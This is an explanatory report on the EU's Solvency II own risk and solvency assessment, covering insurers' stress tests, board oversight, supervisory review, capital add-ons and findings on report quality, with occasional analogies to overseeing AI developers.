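A reverse stress test starts from the failure and works backwards. Suppose the insurer counts falling below its SCR as failure, and assumes that its SCR would again be €105 million. If the reinsurer pays its €25 million, the insurer fails if the storm costs more than €80 million. If the reinsurer pays nothing, that threshold drops to €55 million. The original stress test didn't reveal either threshold because it covered only a storm costing €40 million.

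### Looking ahead three years

The insurer must also project its capital needs over at least the period of its business plan. Suppose the company plans to grow by 10% a year for three years. Its SCR and the cost of a storm grow at the same rate, profits add €5 million a year to own funds, and the reinsurance contract still pays €25 million.

| Year | Own funds (€ million) | SCR (€ million) | Ratio without a storm | Ratio after a storm, with reinsurance |
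|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 160 | 100 | 160% | 138% |
| 1 | 165 | 110 | 150% | 126% |
| 2 | 170 | 121 | 140% | 115% |
| 3 | 175 | 133 | 131% | 105% |

Without a storm, the insurer stays above 130% for all three years. But from next year, a storm would take it below the limit even if the reinsurer paid in full, because the current contract is large enough for the insurer's present business but too small for the business it plans to have.

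Buying more reinsurance might not be enough. By the third year, a storm would raise the SCR to about €140 million. Even if reinsurance paid the whole cost of the storm, own funds of €175 million would be only 125% of the SCR. In this simplified example, the insurer can stay within its limit only if it also grows more slowly or finds more capital. An assessment that covered only the current year wouldn't have shown this.

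### What the board must decide

The board must challenge these results before it approves them. Directors might ask why the test storm costs €40 million rather than €60 million, who the reinsurer is, and what will happen when the contract ends. They must also tell managers what to do if such a storm happens.

To deal with the storm, the board could keep the reinsurance but split it between several reinsurers, so that it depends less on any one of them. Without reinsurance, it would need another €16.5 million of own funds today. It could also insure fewer homes on the coast.

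The board could plan to raise capital after a storm instead, but the plan has to be realistic. EIOPA tells insurers to consider that others may be trying to raise capital at the same time, which is likely if the same storm has hit them all.

Lowering the limit from 130% to 110% would be the cheapest solution. The insurer would then pass the test without reinsurance, but it would be no safer. EIOPA says a major change to risk tolerance limits can require a new ORSA, so the board would at least have to look at the consequences.

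Under Article 45(4), the insurer must take the ORSA into account in its strategic decisions throughout the year. The guidelines specify capital management, business planning and product design as areas where it should do so. Before a major decision, the insurer should work out how the decision would change the latest ORSA results, but it doesn't have to repeat the whole assessment.

For example, suppose the directors want to pay shareholders a dividend of €20 million. This would leave own funds of €140 million and a ratio of 140%, but the ratio would fall to 119% if the storm then happened, even with the reinsurance. The company can pay at most €8.5 million and still have a ratio of 130% after the storm.

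The board sets the 130% limit itself. Under Article 45(7), the ORSA must not serve to calculate a capital requirement, so an insurer's estimate that it needs €130 million doesn't legally oblige it to hold that amount. The SCR can change only under other articles, including one that lets the supervisor impose a capital add-on in certain cases.

This separation gives insurers a reason to be more honest. If every additional risk in the ORSA automatically raised the capital requirement, insurers would try to find fewer risks. They still have some reason to play down bad results, because the supervisor will read them. But policyholders have other protection, since even an insurer that ignores its ORSA must have enough own funds to cover its SCR.

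### Risks that capital can't absorb

Under the guidelines, an insurer should estimate the capital and describe the "other means" it needs to address all its material risks, including those it can't quantify. Reinsurance is one such means, and better controls or a contingency plan could be others.

Suppose an insurer sells nearly all its policies through one bank. If the bank switches to a competitor, the insurer can still pay its existing claims, but it will have few new customers. More capital would give it time to find another way to sell policies, but it would be better to arrange one in advance. The insurer should therefore explain in its ORSA how it will reduce its dependence on the bank. It might estimate the cost of losing the bank as a single figure or a range, or rely mostly on judgement, but it has to show its reasoning.

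Safeguards other than capital can be harder to check. An insurer can show its supervisor that it has €10 million in government bonds, but it can't as easily show that a contingency plan will work. EIOPA expects insurers to assess whether their systems and controls would still be effective under stress, and whether their planned actions depend on conditions that might not hold. For example, a plan to hire extra claims handlers after a storm could fail if every other insurer on the coast is trying to hire the same people.

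This part of the ORSA may be the most relevant to AI developers. Money held in reserve might compensate some victims of a catastrophe, but it wouldn't prevent one. To prevent one, developers rely mainly on safeguards such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or restricting who can use it. An assessment of their risks would therefore depend heavily on whether these safeguards work against someone trying to defeat them.

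### The record and the reports

Under the guidelines, an insurer should have at least an ORSA policy, a record of each ORSA, an internal report and a report to the supervisor. It can refer to existing documents instead of repeating them.

The record should be detailed enough for a qualified outsider to evaluate the assessment. It should include the insurer's assumptions and the reasons for them, the stress tests and how the insurer used the results, and the uncertainty in its data. It should also include planned actions with a timetable, and an account of how the board challenged the work. In the storm example, the record should show that the 138% depends on the reinsurer paying, and whether any director asked about this.

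Once the board has approved the results, the insurer should tell the relevant staff at least the main findings and conclusions. It may send the supervisor its internal report if that report is detailed enough. Using one report saves work and lets the supervisor see what the directors saw, but it may also make the people who write it more cautious about what they tell the directors.

Article 306 of the regulation, which is in EIOPA's *Own-risk and solvency assessment supervisory report*, lists what the insurer must report to the supervisor. The report must present the qualitative and quantitative results, the insurer's conclusions, and its methods and main assumptions. It must compare the insurer's overall solvency needs with its capital requirements and its own funds. It must also describe any quantifiable risks that the SCR doesn't reflect and estimate the size of any significant deviation.

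The European Commission's amendments to the regulation leave this list unchanged. Europalov's *Delegert kommisjonsforordning (EU) 2026/269*, a Norwegian page on EU legislation, dates their publication to 18 February 2026, and the law firm Ashurst expects them to apply from 30 January 2027. Under the amended regulation, insurers must describe the ORSA process, and how it fits into their decision-making, in a separate regular report to the supervisor.

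An insurer currently has two weeks after it concludes the assessment to submit its ORSA report, under Article 312 in EIOPA's *Deadlines*. EIOPA's *Deadlines* for insurance groups, set by Article 373, allow six more weeks for other regular reports but not for the ORSA report.

However, the insurer chooses when to carry out its regular ORSA, and the two weeks don't start until the assessment is finished. In 2018, someone asked EIOPA whether an insurer could submit its report for 2016 in July 2017. EIOPA replied that it would normally expect the board to sign off the year's assessment by the end of December, so the supervisor should receive the report by mid-January. A gap of more than a year between reports would normally be inconsistent with the guidelines.

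An insurance group also has to assess the risks of the group as a whole, including those from its unregulated companies. It has to consider whether problems in one company could spread to others, and whether it could move capital to where it is needed. If one subsidiary needs €30 million and another has €50 million to spare, the group may look safe, but the spare money doesn't help the first subsidiary if the second can't transfer it. With its supervisors' approval, a group can put its own assessment and those of its subsidiaries in a single document.

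### When the assessment can't wait

An insurer must carry out another ORSA without delay after any significant change in its risks. EIOPA's examples include starting a new line of business, transferring a portfolio of policies, and making major changes to reinsurance or to the mix of investments. Outside events can also require another ORSA, and insurers should use what they learned from their stress tests to recognise such events.

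Suppose the reinsurer in the storm example cancels its contract in June. The insurer's ratio is still 160% and its customers' homes are undamaged, but a storm would now reduce the ratio to 114% instead of 138%. If the insurer waited until its regular ORSA in December, the autumn storms could pass before the board had decided what to do.

The insurer initially decides whether a change is significant, and may be tempted to decide that it isn't. Under the guidelines, its ORSA policy should state which circumstances would trigger an extra ORSA. This reduces the problem because the board approves the policy before it knows what will happen. For AI developers, these triggers could matter more than the regular date, because a company may release several new models between annual assessments.

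### What changes in January 2027

The directive currently requires an insurer to carry out the ORSA "regularly", which the guidelines interpret as at least once a year. From 30 January 2027, the European Union's 2025 amendments put the annual cycle into the directive itself. Insurers must still repeat the assessment after a significant change.

Small and non-complex insurers will be allowed to do the regular assessment every two years, unless the supervisor requires it more often. Many captive insurers, which cover the risks of the corporate group they belong to, will also be allowed to do this if they don't provide compulsory liability insurance. Other insurers can ask for the supervisor's approval to use the two-year cycle, but they must declare that they plan no strategic change in the next three years that would affect their risks. All these insurers must still monitor their risks continuously.

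The amendments will also require every insurer to analyse in its ORSA the state of the economy and how the economy and financial markets might develop. This analysis will include interest rates, inflation, the insurer's connections with other financial firms, and catastrophes such as pandemics. Insurers with material exposure to climate change will also have to analyse long-term climate scenarios, unless they are small and non-complex.

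An insurer will also have to assess whether it can pay its debts on time, even under stress. In the storm example, the insurer has to pay its customers' €40 million in claims. If the reinsurer takes six months to pay its €25 million share, the insurer must find that money elsewhere in the meantime. A ratio of 138% doesn't show whether the insurer has enough cash or assets it can sell quickly.

The supervisor will also be able to ask an insurer to analyse two questions, provided the supervisor gives reasons. One is how problems in the wider financial system, such as many investors buying the same assets, could affect the insurer. The other is whether the insurer's own activities could affect the economy or financial markets and become a source of systemic risk (risk to the financial system as a whole).

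Suppose an insurer plans to sell €2 billion of corporate bonds if their credit ratings fall. This may protect its own solvency. But if five large insurers sell the same bonds in the same week, the price may collapse, and pension funds that hold the bonds will lose money too. In an ordinary ORSA, the insurer might treat the sale as a sensible way to reduce risk without considering these other losses.

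An insurer can't easily discover this problem alone, because it doesn't know what its competitors plan to do. Under the amendments, supervisors should therefore combine the results from the insurers they ask and tell those insurers what to consider in future assessments. If another authority is responsible for financial stability, the supervisor must share its findings with that authority.

This analysis of systemic risk is the closest to what an AI developer would have to do, because it covers harm that a company might cause to outsiders. For insurers, it will be an optional addition to the assessment of their own solvency. Small and non-complex insurers will be exempt, as will others that get the supervisor's approval in advance.

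## What do supervisors do with the assessment?

Supervisors consider an ORSA report together with everything else they know about the insurer. Article 36 of the directive requires supervisors to review and evaluate each insurer's strategies, processes and reporting procedures, and to have the power to make insurers correct any weaknesses. In this supervisory review process, supervisors judge how risky the insurer is, examine the areas that concern them, and decide what the insurer must change.

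EIOPA's *Revised Guidelines on supervisory review process* (2026) will apply to supervisors' review of the assessment from 30 January 2027, replacing guidelines from 2015. EIOPA (2026) lists business model analysis, joint inspections and early intervention among the additions. The draft, EIOPA's *Consultation Paper on the proposal for revised Guidelines on supervisory review process* (2025), sets out each step of the review. According to Dillon Eustace, EIOPA later changed some of the wording but not the overall approach.

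### Sorting insurers by risk

Under the draft, the supervisor should make at least a high-level assessment of regular reports when they arrive and consider whether to change its view of the insurer. It reads the ORSA report alongside the insurer's statistical returns, earlier inspection findings, stress test results and press coverage. The regular supervisory report, which describes the business and its governance, may come only every two or three years, depending partly on how risky the supervisor thinks the insurer is. The ORSA report may therefore be the insurer's most recent account of its own risks.

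The supervisor gives each insurer two scores from 1 to 4. The impact class measures how much harm the insurer's failure would do to policyholders and the market. Supervisors base this mainly on figures such as total assets, premiums or the number of policyholders, but a small insurer can score highly because of the type of business it does. The risk class measures how well the insurer could withstand its risks, and insurers least able to do so score 4. Supervisors should normally update both scores every year.

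EIOPA expects supervisors to look first at an insurer's risks without protection, and then at how well the protection works. In the storm example, the ORSA shows that the insurer's ratio after a storm is 114% without reinsurance and 138% with it. A supervisor who doubts the reinsurer will give more weight to the 114% figure.

An ORSA is also evidence about the people running the company. EIOPA suggests that supervisors assess how an insurer carries out its ORSA and whether it uses the results in its decisions. Suppose the directors paid the €20 million dividend even though their ORSA showed that a storm would then reduce the ratio to 119%, below their limit of 130%. The insurer would still have more than enough own funds to cover its SCR, but the supervisor would have learned that the directors don't take their own limit seriously.

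The supervisor uses the scores to write a supervisory plan, which sets how often and how intensively it will examine each insurer. It can consider its own priorities and constraints, but under the draft every insurer should have a complete review at least every three years. Without this minimum, a busy supervisor might go much longer without reviewing insurers that score well and draw little attention.

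### Questions and inspections

Supervisors do much of the detailed review at their desks. At least every three years, and after major changes such as a large merger, they should analyse how the insurer makes money and whether it can continue to do so. They compare the insurer's figures with what it has written in documents such as the ORSA and its business plan. EIOPA wants supervisors to pay special attention when the two don't match.

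For example, the ORSA in the storm example assumed that the business would grow by 10% a year. Suppose the insurer's statistical returns show that it is growing by 25%. If this continued for three years, the SCR would be €195 million instead of €133 million. If own funds grew only as much as the ORSA projected, to €175 million, they would cover only 90% of the SCR, even without a storm. Many of the American insurers that Bohn and Hall studied had also grown rapidly shortly before they failed.

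The supervisor could ask the board why it chose 10%, whether any director questioned the figure, and what the results would be at 25%. The record of the ORSA should already answer some of these questions. The supervisor can also ask for more data or a new analysis, but must give the insurer enough time to respond.

If the answers aren't convincing, or if the supervisory plan calls for it, the supervisor can inspect the insurer on site. It can also visit a company to which the insurer has outsourced work. An inspection lets the supervisor check the claims in the ORSA report. In the storm example, inspectors could read the reinsurance contract to see whether it covers only one storm a year, and ask the claims department how it would cope with thousands of damaged homes.

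Afterwards, the supervisor sends its written conclusions to the people who run the insurer and gives them a reasonable time to respond. The chance to respond protects the insurer from mistakes and may also improve the conclusions.

EIOPA warns that a supervisor's analysis of the business model must never undermine the board's responsibility for running the company. A supervisor can therefore point out that growth of 25% is dangerous and require the insurer to deal with the danger, but shouldn't choose the insurer's customers.

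### What the supervisor can require

The supervisor first decides how serious each weakness is. It should then choose a measure from what EIOPA calls a ladder of intervention, with stronger measures for more serious weaknesses. It must notify the insurer in writing, with a deadline where appropriate, and check that the insurer complies. If the measure doesn't work, the supervisor should reconsider the measure and its plan for the insurer.

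Suppose the supervisor thinks the €40 million test storm is too mild. It might first ask the insurer to repeat the test with a €60 million storm. If the results are bad, the supervisor could require a plan to find more reinsurance before the autumn. If the insurer ignores the requirement and keeps growing, the supervisor has good reason to take stronger action.

The draft also tells supervisors to act when an insurer is in danger of falling below its SCR. They should use both figures and qualitative signs to recognise the danger. The ORSA's projections can help, as in the storm example, where the danger appears only in later years.

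### When a finding raises the capital requirement

An ORSA can't be used to calculate an insurer's capital requirement, but something the insurer reports in it can still lead to a higher one. Under Article 37 of the directive, a supervisor can impose a capital add-on, an extra amount on top of the SCR, after a supervisory review. EIOPA describes this as a power for exceptional circumstances, and the supervisor has to give its reasons. There are four possible grounds:

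- The insurer's risks differ significantly from the assumptions of the standard formula.
- They differ significantly from the assumptions of its internal model.
- Its governance falls significantly short of the required standards.
- Its risks differ significantly from the assumptions behind certain adjustments or transitional measures that it uses.

The first two grounds closely match what the insurer must check in its ORSA. The insurer beside the river has a flood loss of €20 million under the standard formula and €35 million under its own model. Suppose its SCR is €60 million and its own funds are €66 million, a ratio of 110%.

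The supervisor reads about the difference in the ORSA report, asks for the flood model and checks it against past floods and the addresses of the insured homes. It agrees that €35 million is right. The insurer is unlikely to have its worst flood and its other worst losses in the same year, so correcting the figure raises the SCR by less than €15 million. If the correction raises the SCR by €10 million, the insurer's ratio falls to 94%, and the insurer has to show the supervisor how it will recover.

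In a case like this, Article 37 requires the supervisor to consider an internal model before it responds to the ORSA report with an add-on. It can impose the add-on only if requiring such a model would be inappropriate or has not worked, or while the insurer is developing one. For poor governance, it can impose an add-on only if other measures are unlikely to fix the problem soon enough. It must review every add-on at least once a year and remove it once the insurer has corrected the deficiencies that led to it.

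These steps partly keep the ORSA separate from the capital requirement, because the supervisor has to reach its own conclusion. But the flood insurer would still have been better off, at least in the short term, if it had never compared its own model with the formula. How much this discourages honest reporting depends on how often supervisors use the power.

### How often supervisors impose add-ons

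Supervisors very rarely use add-ons. EIOPA (2021) counted 19 insurers with add-ons set in 2019, about one in 150 of the 2,816 insurers in the European Economic Area (the EU countries plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and the United Kingdom. Nine national supervisors set all of these add-ons. According to EIOPA, 21 insurers had add-ons in 2018. The number fell again in 2020, by which time two supervisors had stopped using them (EIOPA, 2021). EIOPA's *Insurance statistics* has more recent figures, up to the end of 2024.

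Add-ons can be large for the insurers that receive them. EIOPA (2018) found that those set in 2017 ranged from 1% to 83% of the SCR, with an average of 30%. But add-ons made up less than 0.5% of the total SCR across all insurers using the standard formula in 2019.

The EIOPA dashboard classifies add-ons by country, type of insurer and legal ground, but not by the evidence that led to them, so it doesn't show whether ORSA findings prompted any of these decisions. The legal grounds suggest that they may have. At the end of 2016, according to William Fry's *EIOPA publishes first report on the use of capital add-ons*, supervisors had imposed nearly all add-ons because an insurer's risks didn't fit the standard formula, a mismatch the ORSA is supposed to reveal. But a supervisor could also discover this from an inspection or the insurer's statistical returns.

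None of the add-ons at the end of 2016 were for poor governance, despite its prominence in EIOPA's study of failures and near misses. This may be sensible, since extra capital gives policyholders more protection but doesn't make managers more competent. Replacing a manager may be more useful. Supervisors have occasionally imposed add-ons for poor governance since then. For example, the dashboard lists one insurer in 2021 with an add-on for both its governance and its poor fit with the standard formula.

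The small numbers have at least two possible explanations. Few insurers may need an add-on, perhaps because those close to getting one reduce their risks or raise capital first, a success the statistics wouldn't show. Or supervisors may be reluctant to use the power. In 2018, EIOPA suggested that the negative image of add-ons, and the amount of judgement needed to decide on and calculate them, might be inhibiting supervisors. It has also had to state that "exceptional" refers to the circumstances of the particular insurer and doesn't limit how many add-ons a supervisor can impose in one market.

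The average rate of one in 150 is somewhat misleading for an insurer deciding what to write in its ORSA. Most insurers have nothing to report that would justify an add-on, so the risk of getting one must be higher for an insurer that reports a large gap between its risks and the formula. Still, the low rate suggests that many insurers can report such a gap without much fear that the supervisor will automatically raise their capital requirement.

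### Comparing insurers with one another

A supervisor can find problems that no single ORSA would reveal. Suppose ten insurers on the same coast each expect to receive €25 million from the same reinsurer after a storm. Each ORSA may be convincing, but together the insurers are counting on €250 million. If the reinsurer can pay only €150 million, each insurer receives 60% of what it expected. That shortfall would take the insurer in the storm example just below its board's limit.

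Only someone who reads all ten reports could see this. In its draft, EIOPA tells supervisors to use market-wide analyses throughout their reviews, and to analyse business models in a structured way so that they can compare insurers with their peers. ORSAs are harder to compare than statistical returns because each insurer chooses its own methods, scenarios and time horizon.

Part of this work will become more systematic from January 2027. Supervisors will combine the macroprudential analyses (analyses of systemic risk) that they can ask insurers to add to their ORSAs, and will give those insurers feedback. Under recital 26 of *Directive (EU) 2025/2 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), EIOPA drafts the criteria for choosing which insurers to ask.

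EIOPA's *Final Report on draft RTS on macroprudential analyses in ORSA and PPP* (2025) combines a threshold of €20 billion in assets with risk-based criteria, which leaves supervisors some discretion. The coastal insurers in the example would probably fall far below the threshold, so their supervisor would have to notice the shared reinsurer through its ordinary reviews.

Feedback alone may not be enough. In the earlier example of five insurers that would all sell the same bonds, an insurer that learns of the others' plans has a reason to sell before they do, while the price is still high. The supervisor might also have to persuade some insurers to change their plans, for example to hold more cash so that they don't need to sell.

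A supervisor of AI developers could use the same method to look for shared weaknesses. If several developers relied on the same kind of filter to block dangerous requests, one new way around it could work against all of them, but each developer's assessment might treat the failure of its filter as an isolated event.

### Sharing a group's assessment across borders

The supervisors of a cross-border insurance group coordinate their work in a forum called a college. In April, EIOPA (2026) published revised guidelines, which will apply from 30 January 2027. They include new provisions on sharing the group's ORSA report within the college, with strict confidentiality safeguards. The insurers don't have to report anything new, because one of the supervisors already has the report.

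Suppose a German insurance group plans to use €30 million from its Spanish subsidiary to rescue its Italian one if necessary. The Spanish supervisor may think the money will remain available for Spanish policyholders. If it reads the group's ORSA, it will learn of the plan and can raise the issue before a crisis. The supervisors should also be able to explain their risk scores to one another, so that their college can form a shared view of the group.

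Supervisors may also inspect an insurer together. Under the draft, a joint inspection team should have access to the insurer's premises, documents and computer systems, and be able to demand explanations. The team writes joint conclusions, but the supervisor in the insurer's home country adopts the measures. If the home supervisor doesn't take account of all the conclusions, it must tell the others why. The other supervisors can use the conclusions to take measures within their own powers, which gives them some protection if the home supervisor is too lenient.

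### The people needed to read the reports

This supervision takes a lot of work. EIOPA's *Report on the use of limitations and exemptions from Solvency II reporting* (2025) counted 119 insurers with reduced reporting duties in 2024, or 5.13% of the total, which implies about 2,320 individual insurers in the European Economic Area. Reviewing each one completely every three years means about 770 reviews a year. If each review took two people three months, the work would require about 390 full-time staff, not counting time spent reading ORSA reports in the other years.

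The number of people who do this work does not seem to be public. Software can check statistical returns for unusual values because they have a standard format, but to judge an ORSA, a supervisor may need to understand flood models, reinsurance contracts, computer security and how boards make decisions. A small national authority may not have an expert in each of these, while the insurer can hire one for the risk that matters most to it.

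EIOPA (2026) reports that it helped national supervisors during 2025 by making country visits, carrying out technical assessments and taking part in colleges and on-site inspections. It stresses, however, that national supervisors remain responsible for the day-to-day oversight of insurers. In its draft guidelines, EIOPA encourages supervisors to experiment with new technology, which could help them sort reports and spot inconsistencies. They will probably still need to talk to the directors to judge whether a board really understood its storm test.

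A supervisor of frontier AI developers would oversee only about a dozen firms, far fewer than an insurance supervisor does, so it could read every report closely and question every board each year. But it would have few similar firms to compare, and it would have to compete with those firms to hire people who know how to test the models.

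## How good have insurers' assessments been?

Most European insurers now have a working ORSA process. Supervisors have often been less happy with the content of the reports, especially the mild stress tests and the lack of evidence that boards used the results.

The earliest findings come from trial reports that British insurers sent to the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) before Solvency II applied. In *Solvency II* (2015), a letter to insurers, the PRA said it had reviewed "a significant number" of them, mostly at a high level. EIOPA (2017) then gathered the observations of 31 national supervisors up to the end of 2016. *ORSA Reports* (2017) contains the analysis by BaFin, the German supervisor. EIOPA had already used BaFin's findings, so the two 2017 reviews rest partly on the same evidence.

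Later reviews were narrower. BaFin's *How insurers can get stress tests right* (2020) is based on spot checks of German reports. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Insurance Newsletter* (2021) describes a desk review of reports from the larger and more important Irish insurers. The Isle of Man Financial Services Authority's *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment Thematic Report and Feedback* (2024) covers small insurers outside the EU, which follow the island's own ORSA rules. The regulator received questionnaires from 93 of them and examined ten in more detail.

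Only the last of these reviews gives the number of firms. The others report that "many" or "some" insurers had a problem, which isn't enough to work out how common it was. Supervisors also publish such reviews to get insurers to improve, so they write more about faults than about good work.

### Boards that don't object

EIOPA found that directors didn't seem to be fully involved in the ORSA and so didn't challenge crucial parts of the process, including the choice of stress tests. BaFin said that many German reports contained only blanket statements that senior management had done its duty. The PRA had also found too little evidence of challenge in some British insurers' documents.

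These supervisors were mostly reading documents, which can leave out a useful challenge from the board. Suppose a director asks why the test storm costs only €40 million, and the head of risk repeats the test with a €60 million storm. If the report includes only the new result, the supervisor can't tell that the board did what it should.

Asking the insurers doesn't help much either. All 93 insurers on the Isle of Man said their boards had steered the assessment, challenged the results and approved the report. This may be true, but because every firm gave the same answer, the regulator can't use it to tell attentive boards from passive ones.

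Some Irish insurers keep better evidence by attaching a record of each ORSA to the report, including the board's discussions, the actions it took and the opinion of the head of the actuarial function. The Central Bank of Ireland found that this record gave it a much better sense of how the insurer used the assessment. According to the PRA (2016), some British firms also had an "ORSA dashboard", a short visual summary with up-to-date figures, which let the board revisit earlier decisions. The PRA also suggested keeping a log of the board's key decisions, with follow-up actions for named people.

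A log is harder to fake if its entries led to actions that left evidence outside the boardroom. For example, if a director asked about the reinsurer in March and the company split the contract between three reinsurers in June, the supervisor can ask to see the contracts.

### Stress tests that change nothing

Stress testing was the weakest part of the British trial reports. The PRA wrote that none of the reports it reviewed contained sufficient evidence of appropriate stress and scenario testing. Five years later, BaFin found many stress tests that had no material effect on the figures they were supposed to test. Often the insurer hadn't evaluated the results, or had written only that its capacity to bear risk was still satisfactory.

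A test may have little effect because the insurer is strong or because the test is weak. BaFin also found that many insurers didn't vary the severity of their tests, so a reader couldn't tell which explanation applied. It encouraged insurers whose capital held up to keep testing and ask what else could go wrong.

Reverse stress tests should prevent this problem, because they start with the insurer's failure and work back to its causes. Yet the Central Bank of Ireland found that the scenarios in some insurers' reverse stress tests threatened neither the SCR nor the lower Minimum Capital Requirement. This might be reasonable if an insurer defined failure differently, for example as losing its credit rating, but otherwise the test was an ordinary stress test.

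On the Isle of Man, 29% of insurers ran no reverse stress test. EU supervisors don't always object to this. EIOPA calls reverse stress testing good practice, and BaFin accepts that an insurer with lower risks may skip the test unless its solvency ratio falls below a certain level. This saves small firms some work, but an insurer with plenty of capital may never examine what could cause it to fail.

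BaFin and the Central Bank of Ireland complained that insurers tested one risk at a time. In the earlier storm example, the insurer has own funds of €160 million, an SCR of €100 million and a limit of 130%. With reinsurance, the storm reduces its ratio to 138%. A fall in the stock market that cost it €20 million and left the SCR unchanged would reduce the ratio to 140%. The insurer passes each test separately. If both happen in the same year, own funds fall to €125 million and the SCR rises to €105 million, so the ratio is 119% and the insurer fails.

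The Irish supervisor pointed to the Covid-19 pandemic as an event that could affect an insurer's investments, claims and sales together. It also found that many insurers in international groups assumed the group would rescue them with money or computer systems, and it expected them to test whether this was realistic. A parent company that has lost money in the same crisis may need its cash elsewhere.

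AI developers could easily repeat these mistakes. A developer might test each safeguard separately against the attacks it was designed to stop, and report that every safeguard worked. Those tests would provide little information about an attacker who gets past two safeguards at once.

### Trusting the standard formula

In 2016, some ORSA reports left out the required check of whether the standard formula suited the insurer's risks. EIOPA also found that insurers relied too heavily on the formula when they estimated their overall solvency needs. EIOPA describes the formula as a model of a hypothetical, average insurer, and expects every real insurer to differ from that average at least slightly.

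On the Isle of Man, only some insurers are required to do this check, and none of them found a material difference. Any one of them may be right, but when all of them reach the same convenient conclusion, it is fair to wonder how hard they looked. About 48% of the island's insurers also said they hadn't considered what extra capital or other resources they might need beyond the regulatory requirement. A significant number had chosen the same target, 150% of the SCR, and the Isle of Man Financial Services Authority reminded them that each insurer should base its target on its own business.

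A subtler problem in the German reports was that several insurers offset the risks they found the formula underestimated against those it overestimated. BaFin allows this only under strict conditions.

Suppose the formula puts an insurer's flood loss at €50 million and its investment loss at €30 million, while the insurer's own figures are €65 million and €15 million. One risk is €15 million too low and the other €15 million too high, so the total looks right. But insurers don't simply add up their risks, because the worst losses rarely happen together. If the two risks are uncorrelated, the usual method is to square each loss, add the squares and take the square root:

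$$\sqrt{50^2+30^2}\approx 58 \qquad \sqrt{65^2+15^2}\approx 67$$

The insurer therefore needs about €67 million, not €58 million. Its risks are more concentrated than the formula assumes, so it benefits less from diversification.

Many German reports also omitted the confidence level behind the insurer's estimate of its overall solvency needs. If an insurer says it needs €90 million but doesn't say whether this would be enough in 99% of years or 99.9%, nobody can compare the figure with its SCR.

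### Missing risks and old figures

EIOPA found that insurers didn't always assess every risk that could matter, and asked them to look more closely at operational, emerging and cyber risks. In some groups, the parent company designed one ORSA process for the whole group, and the subsidiaries' reports then left out important local risks.

The French supervisor, the ACPR, made cyber insurance an inspection priority for 2018, and its findings illustrate how an insurer can overlook a risk. An old factory fire policy may also cover a fire started by a hacker, even though nobody thought about hackers when writing it. According to the ACPR's *Actualités de la supervision en assurance* (2019), few insurers had a complete list of the policies that might cover cyberattacks in this way, and one hadn't started looking for them. The inspections didn't review ORSA reports, but an insurer can't properly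 assess a risk without knowing which of its policies cover it.

Even a complete assessment can be out of date. Many German insurers carried out their ORSA in the autumn but used figures from the end of the previous year, which BaFin considered unsuitable for strategic decisions. If an insurer's business and SCR both grow by 25% a year, an assessment in November that uses figures from the previous December would underestimate the SCR by almost a fifth.

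BaFin had also received relatively few ad hoc ORSA reports, which follow a significant change in an insurer's risks. PwC's *Ad-hoc-ORSA* reports that a BaFin analysis of this practice found room for improvement, although the low number of reports could also mean that little had changed. BaFin's *Are insurers able to identify their risks at an early stage?* (2020) also saw considerable room for improvement in insurers' related duty to detect financial trouble early.

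None of these reviews measured how much text insurers copy from one year's report to the next, but BaFin found many reports padded with general descriptions of the risk management system and the law, which it told insurers to leave out. It also found that insurers often kept their stress tests unchanged without properly explaining why they were still suitable. BaFin lets insurers reuse a test if their risks haven't changed, but they must check each year that it is still appropriate.

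### Reports that don't reach decisions

EIOPA's most serious finding in 2017 was that most boards weren't reflecting ORSA results in their strategic decisions. EIOPA concluded that this didn't meet the legal requirements. At the time, insurers had been under the full rules for only a year, and some had prepared their first reports before they knew exactly how the new capital requirements would affect them.

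By 2021, the Central Bank of Ireland was describing ORSAs as increasingly embedded, with a well-established process at most insurers. A year later, it reviewed how 39 insurers had dealt with climate change in their ORSAs, according to Mondaq's *Central Bank updates reinsurers on key regulatory developments*. Arthur Cox's *CBI Insurance Newsletter for September 2022* reports that one of the bank's conclusions was that insurers should use such assessments to manage risks, not just monitor them.

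British evidence from the same year is similar, although it comes from a stress test that the PRA designed rather than from ORSAs. SDA LLP's *Lessons from the 2022 Insurance Stress Test* reports that firms' modelling had generally improved since 2015, but the PRA still found the governance of the tests too immature, particularly at life insurers. The PRA wanted boards to agree the scenarios and consider the results.

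The exercise also showed why a regulator's scenarios aren't enough. The PRA's *Insurance Stress Test 2022 feedback* concluded that the sector was resilient to the scenarios tested, but noted that the test hadn't measured liquidity problems or the wider effects of higher inflation. It urged insurers to develop their own scenarios.

Insurers do respond when supervisors ask for something specific. The Central Bank of Ireland had told insurers it expected a scenario on the transition to a low-carbon economy, and in Milliman's *2024 ORSA barometer survey*, nearly 80% of respondents in Ireland expected to include one in their next ORSA. A supervisor can therefore easily get insurers to assess a risk they have neglected. But if insurers fill their reports with scenarios the supervisor has suggested, the supervisor will learn less about risks it hasn't thought of.

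It is hard to say how much ORSAs have improved overall, because the reviews cover different countries, firms and questions, and no supervisor has published scores for the same insurers over several years. Insurers also received unequal help from their supervisors. By the end of 2016, 23 of the 31 supervisors had given individual feedback on ORSAs and 20 had given public feedback. Eighteen had given both and six had given neither.

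### Does the assessment change what happens?

A good report is of little use if the insurer would have acted the same way without it. The Central Bank of Ireland came closest to checking ORSAs against what later happened, by comparing projections in some insurers' earlier reports with their later SCRs and own funds.

The insurers tended to be too pessimistic, overestimating their SCRs and underestimating their own funds. The supervisor thought they might have expected too much new business and too little profit. In the storm example, the insurer projects own funds of €165 million and an SCR of €110 million next year, a ratio of 150%. If it grows by 5% instead of the projected 10% and earns €8 million instead of €5 million, the ratio will be 160%.

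Overly pessimistic projections are safer than overly optimistic ones, but a board that gets them every year may stop listening to them. The Central Bank of Ireland found that few insurers had commented on how reliable their past projections were, and told insurers to compare those projections with actual results themselves.

The comparison covered only the insurers' main projections, which assume no disaster, so it can't show whether their estimates for disasters that never happened were right. It also covered a small sample of firms still in business, so it may have missed the insurers with the worst forecasts.

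It is much harder to find out whether ORSAs prevent failures. Comparing insurers with good and bad ORSAs wouldn't work well, because competent managers are likely to write better reports and also run safer companies. Comparing failures before and after January 2016 wouldn't work well either, because Solvency II changed the capital rules, the governance rules and the ORSA at once, and interest rates and markets also changed.

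The 2025 amendments could provide a better comparison, because small insurers that switch to the two-year cycle should be fairly similar to those that only just miss the criteria for it.

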